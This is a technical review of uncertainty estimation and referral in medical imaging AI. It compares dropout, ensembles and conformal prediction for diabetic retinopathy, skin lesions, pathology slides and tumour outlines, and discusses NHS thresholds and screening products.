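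Researchers often compare their networks with an NHS minimum of 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity for sight-threatening disease. These figures come from guidance on human graders. *The management of grading quality* (Taylor and Widdowson, 2015) describes a 20-image online test that graders take at least ten times a year. Graders with sensitivity of 85% or lower, or specificity of 80% or lower, get an amber flag and extra support. Those with sensitivity of 80% or lower get a red flag and must stop grading until a review is complete. The NHS set the thresholds by looking for outliers among 1,200 graders, so the thresholds identify weak graders and are not a standard for approving software.

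The comparison is also uneven. The test is easier than ordinary screening because it uses images on which three expert graders fully agreed, which excludes many ambiguous ones. But graders must answer every question, while researchers score a referring network only on the images it keeps.

### Leibig and colleagues: the founding study

Leibig and colleagues were the first to test dropout-based referral on a large medical dataset. Their photographs came from a competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. They used 35,126 for training and 53,576 for testing, and about 73% of the photographs showed no retinopathy. They started from the weights of a network that had done well in the competition and replaced its final layers. After each convolutional layer, which detects small patterns across the image, they added dropout with a 20% chance of switching off each unit. They trained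 one network to detect retinopathy that was mild or worse and another to detect retinopathy that was moderate or worse.

Leibig and colleagues ran each test image through the network 100 times, which took less than 0.2 seconds per image, and used the standard deviation of the outputs as the uncertainty score. They also tested the network on Messidor, a separate collection of 1,200 images that it was not trained on.

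For mild onset, accuracy on the Kaggle test images was about 87% with random referral. Referring the most uncertain 20% raised accuracy on the rest to at least 90%. Out of 1,000 images, the network would misclassify about 130, and at most 80 of those errors would remain among the 800 images not referred. The 200 referred images would therefore include at least 50 errors, about twice as many as random referral would catch. The network may still have correctly classified up to three-quarters of the images referred to a doctor.

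AUC on the retained images rose in every setting:

| Test images | Network | Onset | All images | 80% retained | 70% retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | New dropout network | Mild | 0.889 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Kaggle | New dropout network | Moderate | 0.927 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Messidor | New dropout network | Mild | 0.936 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Messidor | New dropout network | Moderate | 0.955 | 0.973 | 0.978 |
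| Kaggle | Original competition network | Mild | 0.911 | 0.925 | 0.932 |
| Kaggle | Original competition network | Moderate | 0.947 | 0.954 | 0.956 |

The original competition network had dropout only in its last layers and processed images of both of a patient's eyes together. For moderate onset, its AUC without any referral was the same as the new network achieved after referring 20% of the images to experts.

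On Messidor, the new networks met the NHS thresholds without referral. On the Kaggle images, they had to refer up to 20%, depending on the network and the task. Leibig and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process on features from the last hidden layer. It matched dropout when no images were referred but gained less from referral. They suspected this was partly because their preferred approximation had failed to converge, so they had to use a cruder one.

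### What the uncertainty tracked

The most uncertain images came mainly from the grades on either side of the class boundary (0 and 1 for mild onset, 1 and 2 for moderate). Some of this is unavoidable because the grades divide a gradual disease process into steps. Lemay, Hoebel and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout*, found a related pattern in four other medical tasks, including one on an eye disease of premature babies. They gave networks two or more images of the same patient, usually from the same visit, and the outputs differed most near the class boundaries. Averaging over dropout passes reduced the differences for classification networks, with no further gain after about 20 passes.

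Closeness to the boundary doesn't explain all the uncertainty that Leibig and colleagues measured. When they lowered the threshold to a standard deviation of about 0.1, the network referred fewer than 25% of the images, but their mix of grades was already similar to that of the whole test set. Performance kept improving up to at least 50% referral, so the uncertainty was also useful for finding errors on images well away from the boundary.

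The network was also more likely to refer images from patients whose two eyes had different labels. At a threshold of 0.2, their images made up nearly 20% of those referred but only about 8% of those retained. Leibig and colleagues consider the disease state of such patients undefined and conclude that the network is uncertain where a doctor would be. Their evidence is indirect because the graders did not record how sure they were. Patients with one healthy and one diseased eye may often have early disease, which would place both eyes near the boundary. This finding would then largely repeat the one about grades.

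The uncertainty score was less useful for recognising images that did not belong in the test. Leibig and colleagues ran 49,101 everyday photographs from the ImageNet collection through the networks. Uncertainty was higher on average for these photographs than for retinal images, but it was also high for many ordinary retinal images from Kaggle, so a threshold could not reliably separate the two groups. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, separated them better. The researchers trained it on the features that the disease network extracted from retinal images, and its reconstruction errors were clearly larger for ImageNet photographs. A clinic that wants to catch unusable images would therefore do better with a separate check than with the uncertainty score alone.

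### The deterministic score and random referral

Leibig and colleagues also switched dropout off and used the entropy of the single output as the uncertainty score. For mild onset, referring up to about 30% of the images by this score gave a lower AUC than referring images at random. They concluded that their results required Bayesian methods.

They did not test whether using AUC contributed to this result, so the following explanation is an inference. Referring diseased patients with middling scores can lower AUC even while accuracy rises, as in the earlier example with 140 images. This is especially likely with mild onset, where some diseased patients have such faint signs that the network scores them like healthy ones.

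Accuracy would fall below that of random referral only if outputs near 0.5 were correct more often than outputs near 0 or 1, which would be odd for a trained network. Leibig and colleagues plotted accuracy only for dropout and random referral. The deterministic score may well have raised accuracy while lowering AUC.

But AUC cannot explain the whole difference, because dropout was also scored by AUC and its score rose. The entropy of dropout's average output worked about as well as the standard deviation, so dropout's advantage came largely from a better average output and did not depend on measuring the spread. The advantage also varied between networks, and the original competition network's deterministic output was a usable guide to uncertainty. The experiment is good evidence for averaging over dropout passes in the new networks, but weak evidence that deterministic scores are generally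 worse than chance.

### Filos and colleagues: the same networks with and without dropout

Filos and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in 2019, which Band and colleagues later developed into a larger benchmark. The 2019 study used the same Kaggle photographs with moderate onset and reported accuracy as well as AUC. Each network had about 2.5 million parameters and started from random weights, and Filos and colleagues trained nine models for each method. The deterministic and dropout results come from the same trained networks and differ only in whether dropout was off, or on for 100 passes. All methods except random referral ranked images by predictive entropy, which is equivalent to ranking them by how close the output was to 0.5.

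| Method | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, 70% retained | Accuracy, 50% retained | AUC, 70% retained | AUC, 50% retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random referral | 84.2% | 84.3% | 84.8% | 0.820 | 0.818 |
| Deterministic | 84.2% | 84.9% | 86.1% | 0.823 | 0.849 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 84.3% | 85.0% | 88.1% | 0.840 | 0.866 |
| Deep ensemble | 84.6% | 86.1% | 89.9% | 0.849 | 0.872 |
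| Monte Carlo dropout | 84.5% | 87.1% | 91.3% | 0.852 | 0.878 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 85.3% | 88.1% | 92.4% | 0.854 | 0.881 |

Dropout was 2.2 percentage points more accurate than the deterministic score with 70% of the images retained, and 5.2 points more accurate with 50% retained. For every 1,000 images, that means about 90 undetected errors instead of 106 when 30% are referred, and 44 instead of 70 when 50% are referred. The deterministic score was only slightly better than random referral, but it was not worse at either rate, even in AUC. This result is for moderate onset, so it does not contradict what Leibig and colleagues found for mild onset.

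These networks were weak classifiers. Only 19.2% of the test images show moderate or worse disease, so a program that called every image healthy would have an accuracy of 80.8%. Training gave extra weight to diseased images, which tends to raise sensitivity and lower accuracy. Without referral, the networks' AUC was about 0.82, compared with 0.927 for Leibig and colleagues' network on the same task. Dropout reached only 0.878 even after referring half of the images to experts. A weak classifier leaves more errors for referral to catch, so a clinic with a good classifier may gain less than 5.2 points.

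Filos and colleagues attribute dropout's advantage to epistemic uncertainty. But they ranked images by two-class predictive entropy, so their experiment shows only that the average of 100 passes ranks images better than one deterministic output.

Mean-field variational inference gained less from referral than dropout did, although it had ranked ahead of dropout in an earlier comparison on small datasets. Filos and colleagues suspect that researchers had tuned their methods too closely to those datasets. The mean-field network's smaller size may also explain part of the difference, because Filos and colleagues gave it fewer channels to offset its doubled parameter count.

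### Sets of grades with a coverage guarantee

Newer systems still use dropout to flag images for review. In *DRetNet*, Okuwobi, Liu and colleagues (2025) combine dropout with image enhancement and hand-designed features and report an accuracy of 92.7%. They tested the contribution of the uncertainty estimates by removing them along with a two-stage classifier, which lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. That drop could come from either component, and it doesn't measure how many errors a clinic would catch by referring a given share of its patients.

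Conformal prediction gives a set of possible grades instead of an uncertainty score, and the set contains the true grade with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works with any classifier, Bayesian or not. Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, tested several versions on APTOS, a collection of 3,662 photographs from an Indian eye hospital. The simplest works as follows:

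1. Train a classifier and set aside $n$ other images for calibration. Hasan and colleagues used 366.
2. For each calibration image, compute the score $s = 1 - p_{\text{true}}$, where $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability the classifier gives to the true grade.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest, as the threshold $\hat q$. For 90% coverage, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the position is 331.
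4. For a new image, include every grade with a probability of at least $1-\hat q$.

If $\hat q$ is 0.8, a photograph with probabilities of 0.02, 0.13, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.05 for grades 0 to 4 gets the set {2, 3}. The guarantee requires the new image and the calibration images to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source in no particular order. The new image's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 367 scores. The set contains the true grade if this score is among the lowest 331, which has a probability of at least 331/367, or just over 90%.

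The method worked as intended on familiar APTOS images. With EfficientNet-B0, a small network, the sets contained the true grade for 90.5% of the images and averaged 1.2 grades. Some sets skipped a grade, such as {1, 3}, which is hard to interpret as a level of disease. Hasan and colleagues therefore also built sets by starting from the most probable grade and adding its neighbours. These sets contained the true grade for 94.0% of the images and averaged 1.5 grades.

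A set of possible grades can show whether uncertainty about the grade affects the decision to refer. If patients are referred from grade 2 (moderate disease) upward, a patient with the set {2, 3} should be referred whichever grade is correct, but with {1, 2} the decision depends on the true grade. Hasan and colleagues suggest referring a patient whenever the highest grade in the set reaches a chosen level, though they have not tested this rule in a clinic. With that level at grade 2, the rule would miss a patient with moderate or worse disease only if the set left out the true grade, which should happen for at most 10% of patients.

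That limit applies to all patients together, so a screening programme could meet it and still miss more than half of the patients with moderate or worse retinopathy. Among 1,000 patients with as much disease as the Kaggle test set, 192 would have retinopathy that severe. The limit allows 100 prediction sets to omit the true grade, and all 100 could belong to these patients. A screening programme would need adequate coverage for each grade separately.

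The guarantee also no longer holds when the images come from another source. On IDRiD, another Indian collection, coverage with the simplest method fell to 65.7% overall and 30.2% for severe disease. Using sets of neighbouring grades raised coverage for severe disease to 71.0%, still far below the 90% target.

### Uncertainty in screening products

Automated grading is already in clinical use. Retinal Physician lists three systems cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration: LumineticsCore, EyeArt and AEYE-DS. The first clearance came in 2018, after a trial in primary care with 900 patients. The software detected 87.2% of those with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of the rest. Scotland and Portugal use software for the first reading of screening photographs.

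The UK National Screening Committee describes automated grading systems as sorting images into "disease", "no disease" or "ungradable". In Scotland, a human grader looks at the images that the software labels "disease" or "ungradable". Under a 2024 proposal for England, human graders would also look at a random 10% of the images labelled "no disease". The committee's review found that most systems were as good as human graders at detecting more severe disease but worse at recognising healthy eyes. The committee still did not recommend automated grading when it opened a consultation in May (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence in the diabetic eye*, 2026).

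In these pathways, an image goes to a person because the software predicts disease or cannot read the photograph. There is no separate category for sharp images with uncertain predictions. A manufacturer could still use an uncertainty estimate inside the software, for instance to decide which images are ungradable, but users could not tell this from the three categories. It is also unclear how much model uncertainty overlaps with poor image quality. Leibig and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of the Kaggle images are ungradable by UK standards, but they did not determine how many of those images had uncertain predictions.

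An extra category for uncertain images might add little to a pathway in which a person already checks every image that the software classifies as diseased. Uncertainty could only change what happens to patients whom the software classifies as healthy. If uncertainty is measured by predictive entropy, sending the most uncertain of these patients to a grader is the same as lowering the cutoff for disease. With a cutoff of 0.5, for example, referring everyone with a predicted probability of disease between 0.3 and 0.5 has the same effect as setting the cutoff at 0.3.

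A Bayesian network would therefore have to provide better probabilities, or its passes would have to disagree about diseased patients whose average score is low. A programme could test this by having graders check the most uncertain tenth of the images the software labels healthy, as well as a random tenth. It could then compare how much missed disease they find with what a lower cutoff would have caught. It would still need the random sample to estimate how much disease the software misses overall.

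## Referral in dermatology, pathology and radiology

Networks that screen retinas or classify skin lesions make one prediction per photograph. A pathology slide is too large to process in one piece, so the software has to combine about a thousand predictions or more into one diagnosis. In radiology, many networks outline tumours, and the uncertainty is about where the tumour's edge lies. Each specialty therefore needs its own way of reducing the network's outputs to one score per patient. With a poor method, referral can work worse than picking patients at random.

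### Dermatology: one photograph, seven diagnoses

In *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, Mobiny, Singh and Nguyen (2019) tested dropout on HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 magnified photographs of skin lesions in seven categories, including melanoma, ordinary moles and basal cell carcinoma. They kept a fifth of the images for testing and made sure no lesion appeared in both the training and test sets. They started from three standard networks already trained on everyday photographs and tried dropout at different positions and rates. Dropout in the first layers made all three networks less accurate, so they placed it in later layers.

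Averaging over dropout passes raised accuracy by 1.39 percentage points for VGG-16, 1.92 for ResNet-50 and 2.24 for DenseNet-169. DenseNet-169 was the best of the three, going from 81.35% to 83.59%. It beat its ordinary version after only two passes and reached its best accuracy after ten, which took less than 0.1 seconds per image.

Mobiny and colleagues ranked the test images by predictive entropy. With seven classes, this score no longer depends on a single probability. A prediction split evenly between melanoma and mole has an entropy of 1 bit, and one spread evenly over all seven classes has 2.8 bits. Accuracy on the retained images rose to 90% when the system referred 25% of the test images and to 95% when it referred 40%.

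The paper's discussion section gives lower referral rates, 20% and 25%, for the same two accuracies, but these are hard to believe because they imply that the network is wrong more often on images it is somewhat less uncertain about. The network makes about 164 errors per 1,000 images. At the lower rates, the 200 most uncertain images would include 84 of those errors, an error rate of 42%, and the next 50 would include about 42, an error rate of about 85%.

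Mobiny and colleagues calculated how accurate the network and a dermatologist would be together, without having any dermatologists take part in the experiment. They assumed that the dermatologist is right on 60% to 80% of images, a range taken from earlier studies of beginners and experienced doctors. If the dermatologist is right on 80%, the team reaches almost 90% accuracy when the network refers 35% of the images. If the dermatologist is right on 60%, the network does better alone, because at a referral rate of 25% it would be right on about 64% of the images it refers. The calculation also assumes that dermatologists do as well on the referred images as on the others.

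Referral raised accuracy for five of the seven categories but did not help with melanoma or dermatofibroma, a benign growth. For these two, the uncertainty scores of wrong and correct predictions did not differ significantly. Averaging over passes also brought no significant gain for melanoma. A clinic that adopted the system for its 95% accuracy on retained images would therefore get little protection against the error it most wants to avoid, a melanoma classified as harmless with low uncertainty.

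### Pathology: from tiles to a slide

Pathologists diagnose many cancers by looking at thin, stained slices of tissue under a microscope. Software cuts a scanned slide into small square tiles, classifies each tile and combines the results.

Syrykh, Abreu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning*, trained networks to tell follicular lymphoma from follicular hyperplasia, a benign swelling of the lymph nodes that can look very similar. They used 378 lymph nodes, 197 of them with lymphoma, and cut the slides into 320,000 tiles at several magnifications. The networks classified 91% of the test tiles correctly. Averaging the tile predictions for each slide gave a slide-level AUC between 0.92 and 0.99, depending on the magnification. Slide diagnoses were best at the magnification where single tiles were hardest to classify,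 because each slide yields more non-overlapping tiles there and their errors cancel out better.

Syrykh and colleagues used the variance across dropout passes as the uncertainty score. At two of the magnifications, when they removed the most uncertain 10% of slides, the network detected every lymphoma in the rest, with about 2% false alarms. To reach perfect accuracy, they had to remove 36% of the slides with a single threshold, but only 23% with separate thresholds for slides that the network called lymphoma and slides that it called hyperplasia. The typical standard deviation was 0.02 for lymphoma predictions and 0.04 for hyperplasia predictions, so a value of 0.03 is high for lymphoma but ordinary for hyperplasia. A single threshold would therefore refer many hyperplasia slides that the network had classified correctly.

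The score was much less useful on slides from other laboratories, which stain tissue differently. Networks trained only on slides from the researchers' hospital in Toulouse had a perfect AUC on other slides from that hospital, but an AUC of 0.63 to 0.69 on outside slides. A threshold that rejected at most 10% of the hospital's own slides rejected more than half of the outside ones. This is a useful warning, but accuracy on the remaining outside slides was no better than on all of them.

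*Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology* (Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn et al., 2022) presents networks that distinguish two common lung cancers, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, which require different treatment. Dolezal and colleagues object that earlier pathology studies, including the one on lymphoma, chose their thresholds by hand after the uncertainty scores of the test slides were known. A hospital has to fix its threshold before the next patient's slide arrives, so Dolezal and colleagues set all thresholds on training data.

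Their method runs each tile $i$ through the network 30 times with dropout and records the mean $\mu_i$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the outputs. It then works as follows:

1. Discard every tile whose $\sigma_i$ is not below a threshold $\theta_{\text{tile}}$. Call the set of remaining tiles $K$.
2. Average the predictions of the remaining tiles to get the prediction for the slide, $\mu_{\text{slide}} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{i \in K}\mu_i$.
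3. Average their standard deviations to get the uncertainty of the slide, $\sigma_{\text{slide}} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{i \in K}\sigma_i$.
4. Report a diagnosis if $\sigma_{\text{slide}}$ is below a second threshold $\theta_{\text{slide}}$. Otherwise mark the slide as low-confidence, so that a pathologist can review it.

A made-up slide with four tiles shows the effect if $\theta_{\text{tile}}$ is 0.05.

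| Tile | Mean probability of squamous cell carcinoma | Standard deviation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.02 | Keep |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.04 | Keep |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.12 | Discard |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.10 | Discard |

The average over all four tiles is 0.65, but the slide's prediction is 0.90, with an uncertainty of 0.03. Discarding tiles makes sense because much of a slide shows nothing relevant. Two pathologists who reviewed samples of low-confidence tiles found mostly ambiguous tumour or normal lung tissue.

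The formula for slide uncertainty averages the uncertainties of the individual tiles but leaves out disagreement between them. If half of the remaining tiles had a probability of 0.95 and the other half 0.05, all with a standard deviation of 0.03, the slide's prediction would be 0.5 but its uncertainty would still be 0.03.

Dolezal and colleagues chose each threshold by treating uncertainty as a test for wrong predictions and maximising Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. They did this five times, each on a different held-out fifth of the training slides. They then used the lowest of the five tile thresholds and the highest of the five slide thresholds. They applied the final network, trained on 941 slides, to two outside collections without changing the thresholds.

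| Outside collection | Patients | Accuracy of an ordinary network, all patients | Accuracy of the dropout network, high-confidence patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPTAC, from several institutions | 416 | 85.3% | 97.5% |
| Mayo Clinic | 186 | 94.1% | 100% |

About a quarter of predictions in this application were low-confidence. The dropout network averages over forward passes, discards uncertain tiles and leaves out uncertain patients, so the improvement comes from all three changes together.

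The gain disappeared when one cancer was ten times as common as the other in the training data, perhaps because the largest such experiment had only 26 slides of the rarer cancer. Dolezal and colleagues also tested the network on 4,015 slides of tumours that were neither adenocarcinoma nor squamous cell carcinoma, so both of its possible answers were wrong. The network marked 78.5% of them as low-confidence and gave the other 862 a confident diagnosis.

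Other researchers have adopted parts of these methods. *Uncertainty-aware deep-learning model for prediction of supratentorial hematoma expansion* applies the dropout procedure of Dolezal and colleagues to CT scans of patients with bleeding in the brain. *Automated HER2 Scoring with Uncertainty Quantification Using Lensfree Holography and Deep Learning* describes a system that grades breast cancer tissue for HER2, a protein that guides treatment. The system sets a separate threshold for each of four grades, as Syrykh and colleagues did for their two diagnoses. It scores each prediction by dividing the network's ordinary confidence by the standard deviation over 256 dropout passes, so a prediction needs both high confidence and little variation between passes to meet the threshold.

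### Radiology: uncertainty about an outline

Before radiotherapy for cancer of the oropharynx, the part of the throat behind the mouth, a doctor outlines the tumour on a combined PET and CT scan to show where the radiation should go. Doctors often disagree about this outline. The usual measure of agreement between two outlines $A$ and $B$ is the Dice coefficient:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

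Here $|A|$ is the number of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) inside outline $A$. Identical outlines have a Dice coefficient of 1 and outlines that don't overlap have 0. For this tumour, the average between experts' outlines is about 0.61.

In *Application of simultaneous uncertainty quantification and segmentation for oropharyngeal cancer use-case*, Sahlsten, Jaskari and colleagues (2024) trained networks on 224 scans and tested them on 67 from a cancer centre in Texas. They compared a deep ensemble of five networks with a version that ran each network 60 times with dropout. The two performed about equally well, with a mean Dice coefficient of 0.716 for the plain ensemble and 0.720 for the dropout version.

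Each scan has about three million voxels, and the network gives each one a probability of belonging to the tumour. Scans with a higher total entropy across all voxels had slightly better outlines on average, so this total, the obvious score for a whole scan, failed to identify poor outlines. A likely reason is that the uncertain voxels lie along the tumour's edge. A large tumour has more edge and so more entropy, but an error of a few millimetres hardly lowers its Dice coefficient.

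Sahlsten and colleagues tried eight scores, and the best was the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the tumour's volume across passes divided by the mean volume. If three passes give volumes of 9, 10 and 11 millilitres, the score is 0.08. If they give 2, 10 and 18, it is 0.65. The score had a correlation of −0.72 with the Dice coefficient, so scans with unstable volumes usually had poor outlines. The score could still be low when passes outline equal volumes in different places.

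Sahlsten and colleagues then simulated referral by removing the most uncertain scans one at a time until they had referred 90%, which left about seven. For the dropout version, the Dice coefficient of the retained scans, averaged over this range, was 0.782 when they ranked scans by the coefficient of variation. It was 0.681 when they ranked scans by the average entropy of the single passes, summed over all voxels. That is below the 0.720 for all scans, so ranking by this entropy did worse than random referral would be expected to do.

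They also tested thresholds fixed in advance. For each threshold, they used the training scans to find the level of uncertainty that corresponded to a chosen Dice coefficient. These are the results for dropout with the coefficient of variation:

| Dice coefficient used to set the threshold | Scans retained | Mean Dice coefficient of retained scans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 67 of 67 | 0.720 |
| 0.85 | 47 of 67 | 0.769 |
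| 0.90 | 2 of 67 | 0.876 |

On the new hospital's scans, results fell short of the thresholds' targets. A threshold meant to give an average Dice coefficient of 0.80 referred no patients, although the average was only 0.720. Another, meant to give 0.90, left almost all the work to doctors.

Sahlsten and colleagues emphasise that the coefficient of variation correctly predicted for 86.6% of the scans whether the outline would reach the experts' average of 0.61. Their percentages imply that it flagged five scans, four of them correctly, and missed eight other poor outlines. Since 55 of the 67 outlines were good enough, approving every outline would have been right for 82.1% of the scans.

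Dropout may not be the best source of uncertainty for outlines. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) describes dropout's uncertainty maps as diffuse, because they mark large regions as somewhat uncertain instead of the precise places where the outline is wrong. Test-time augmentation, an alternative, runs altered copies of the image, such as mirrored ones, through an unchanged network and measures how much the outputs differ. In *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), it detected poor outlines better than dropout in all 24 comparisons, which covered four datasets, two scores and runs of two, four or six passes. Dropout might do as well with more passes.

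### How much a result on 73 ultrasound images can show

Ali, Sallow and Hassan (2026), in *Bayesian deep learning with selective inference for uncertainty-aware breast ultrasound classification*, classified breast ultrasound images as normal, benign or malignant. They combined two networks, ran them with dropout, and kept only the predictions that passed confidence and entropy thresholds, which they had chosen on separate validation images. Accuracy was 93.16% on all 117 test images and 97.26% on the 73 whose predictions they kept.

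The system made eight errors in total, two of them on retained images. The 44 referred images therefore included six errors and 38 correct predictions. Random referral would have caught about three of the eight errors.

With so few errors, the accuracy on retained images is uncertain. A common way to calculate the range of true accuracies compatible with a result is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

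For a 95% interval, $z$ is 1.96. With $\hat p = 71/73$ and $n = 73$, the interval runs from 90.5% to 99.2%, so the true error rate on retained images could be below 1% or above 9%. The interval for all 117 images is 87.1% to 96.5%, which overlaps considerably with the first.

The same 73 images count towards both figures, so the overlap doesn't mean that referral had no effect. As a better check, 44 images picked at random would include at least six of the eight errors only about 3% of the time. The score therefore probably finds errors, but the size of the gain remains very uncertain.

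The images come from BUSI, a small public collection that contains duplicates. If copies of one image end up in both the training and the test set, a network can score well by recognising them. Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, measured this effect on a public collection of 7,200 brain MRI images. Accuracy was 98.9% with a random split, but almost half of the images had near-copies in the collection. In the final study, which kept all copies of an image on the same side of the split, two networks reached 96.2% and 96.4%. Referring the 5% of test images with the highest predictive entropy raised accuracy on the rest to 98.0% for both networks, so the referred images accounted for about half of all errors.

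### Bayesian scores against softmax confidence

Mobiny and colleagues compared dropout referral with random referral, and Dolezal and colleagues compared it with an ordinary network that referred nobody. Neither comparison shows that referral needs a Bayesian network, because the softmax confidence of an ordinary network might have picked out the same cases.

In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) compared nine confidence scores on six datasets: colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and the Kaggle retinal photographs. The scores included Monte Carlo dropout, two other Bayesian approximations and ensembles of three networks. Some earlier comparisons had taken the softmax baseline from a network trained without dropout, which mixes up the effect of training with dropout and the effect of using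 it to score uncertainty. Bernhardt and colleagues avoided this by training all their networks with dropout and leaving it on at test time only for the dropout scores.

No score consistently beat softmax confidence. The same was true with two other network designs for the methods that did not need separate training. Ensembles classified images more accurately but were not consistently better at detecting their own errors. Softmax confidence was far from perfect but clearly better than chance, with a failure AUC above 0.75 on every dataset.

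*Calibrated Bayesian Deep Learning for Explainable Decision Support Systems* (2026) reports improved calibration in pneumonia screening, retinopathy detection and skin lesion identification, but better calibration alone does not show that its scores rank errors better.

Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, were somewhat more favourable to dropout. They used the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which also rewards a method for making fewer errors in the first place. These are their results on images like the training data, in percent, where lower is better:

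| Task | Softmax confidence, one run | Softmax confidence, average of dropout passes | Average entropy of the single passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3 | 14.9 | 15.1 |
| Skin lesions | 0.544 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3 | 12.6 | 13.3 |
| Lung nodules on CT | 6.69 | 5.80 | 5.68 |

Softmax confidence from averaged dropout passes was the best method overall, though the gain on chest X-rays was small. The skin lesion results with and without dropout were identical to three digits, and they stayed identical in three further tests on altered or unfamiliar images. This suggests that switching dropout on barely changed that network's outputs, so the result is weak evidence about dropout in general. Bungert and colleagues conclude that no score they tested is reliable enough for clinical use.

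Neither benchmark tested how much the dropout passes disagree, which is the information that only a Bayesian network or an ensemble can add. Bernhardt and colleagues tested the softmax confidence and the entropy of the averaged output, and Bungert and colleagues added the average entropy of the single passes. The dropout rate may also matter, because switching off fewer units makes the passes more alike. Bernhardt and colleagues switched off 10% of the units, while Mobiny and colleagues used rates of 20% to 50%.

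The best evidence that disagreement helps comes from chest X-rays. In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 137,593 X-rays from one hospital to recognise eight findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Ranking its predictions by how far the ordinary output was from 0.5 gave a failure AUC of 0.74. Adding the uncertainty from 30 dropout passes raised it to 0.77. The gain before rounding was 0.023 (95% interval 0.014 to 0.033), so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

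This result is compatible with the negative benchmarks. Bernhardt and colleagues replaced softmax confidence with dropout scores, while Hauke and colleagues added dropout scores to it. A score can be no better than softmax confidence by itself and still reveal some errors that softmax confidence misses. On current evidence, a hospital could expect a modest improvement from combining the two, but it would have to run each image through the network many times.

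Hauke and colleagues also tested whether a decision-maker could use the extra information. An AI agent received the network's results for 500 patients and decided, for each finding, whether to accept a diagnosis or escalate it, for instance to a radiologist. The agent caught 63% of the network's errors when given the raw predictions and uncertainties, and 79% when given only a yes-or-no warning computed from the same numbers. On the more uncertain half of the findings, the warning reduced confident misdiagnoses from 8.5% to 2.7%, partly because the agent escalated 84% of these findings instead of 66%. With a warning computed from the ordinary prediction alone, the share of errors caught was 11 percentage points higher than with the raw prediction. Much of the benefit therefore came from converting the numbers into a warning before the agent received them, with or without dropout.

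## Referral when the scanner, hospital or population changes

A hospital that buys a referral system will usually run it on images from different cameras and patients than those in the training set. Band and colleagues built their RETINA benchmark to measure how well referral works under such conditions. One experiment tests networks trained on the American Kaggle photographs with images from India, and the other tests networks on more severe disease than the training images showed.

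### RETINA on familiar photographs

Band and colleagues used only ResNet-50s, a standard design with about ten times as many parameters as the networks of Filos and colleagues. They trained the networks on 35,126 photographs to recognise moderate or worse retinopathy and tested them on 42,670 others. They compared six methods, each as a single network and as an ensemble of three, making twelve in all. The six were the deterministic network, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference and three variants of variational inference. Of these variants, the radial method draws the random weights in a way that makes training less noisy, the function-space method approximates a distribution over the network's outputs instead of its weights, and the rank-1 method multiplies fixed weights by a small set of random factors. Each Bayesian network made five passes per image, and the researchers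 ranked images by predictive entropy for every method.

On the American test images, dropout's accuracy rose from 90.9% without referral to 97.4% when it referred half the images. The deterministic network gained slightly more, going from 88.6% to 95.9%, so most of the benefit of referral did not require a Bayesian network. Dropout's lead after referral was 1.5 percentage points, compared with 5.2 in the earlier study by Filos and colleagues, where small deterministic networks gained little from referral. The 1.5-point lead also includes the effect of training with dropout, because the deterministic networks here were trained and tuned separately.

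### The same networks on Indian photographs

The Indian test set has 2,929 images from the APTOS collection. Hasan and colleagues later tested prediction sets on the same collection. The table gives the results for all twelve methods, in percent.

| Method | Accuracy on American images, 0% and 50% referred | Accuracy on Indian images, 0%, 50% and 70% referred | AUC on Indian images, 0%, 50% and 70% referred |
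|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 88.6, 95.9 | 86.2, 87.6, 85.4 | 92.2, 80.1, 55.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9, 97.4 | 86.8, 88.1, 88.2 | 94.0, 87.4, 65.3 |
| Mean-field | 85.7, 94.5 | 84.1, 92.1, 92.7 | 91.4, 93.8, 93.0 |
| Radial | 74.2, 81.8 | 71.8, 81.5, 85.9 | 90.7, 82.0, 66.4 |
| Function-space | 89.8, 96.4 | 87.6, 90.7, 89.8 | 94.1, 90.6, 77.2 |
| Rank-1 | 87.7, 95.3 | 86.2, 91.4, 89.5 | 92.5, 90.1, 75.1 |
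| Deep ensemble | 90.3, 97.2 | 87.5, 92.4, 90.1 | 94.2, 91.2, 67.4 |
| Dropout ensemble | 91.6, 97.8 | 87.6, 88.0, 87.7 | 94.1, 86.8, 62.3 |
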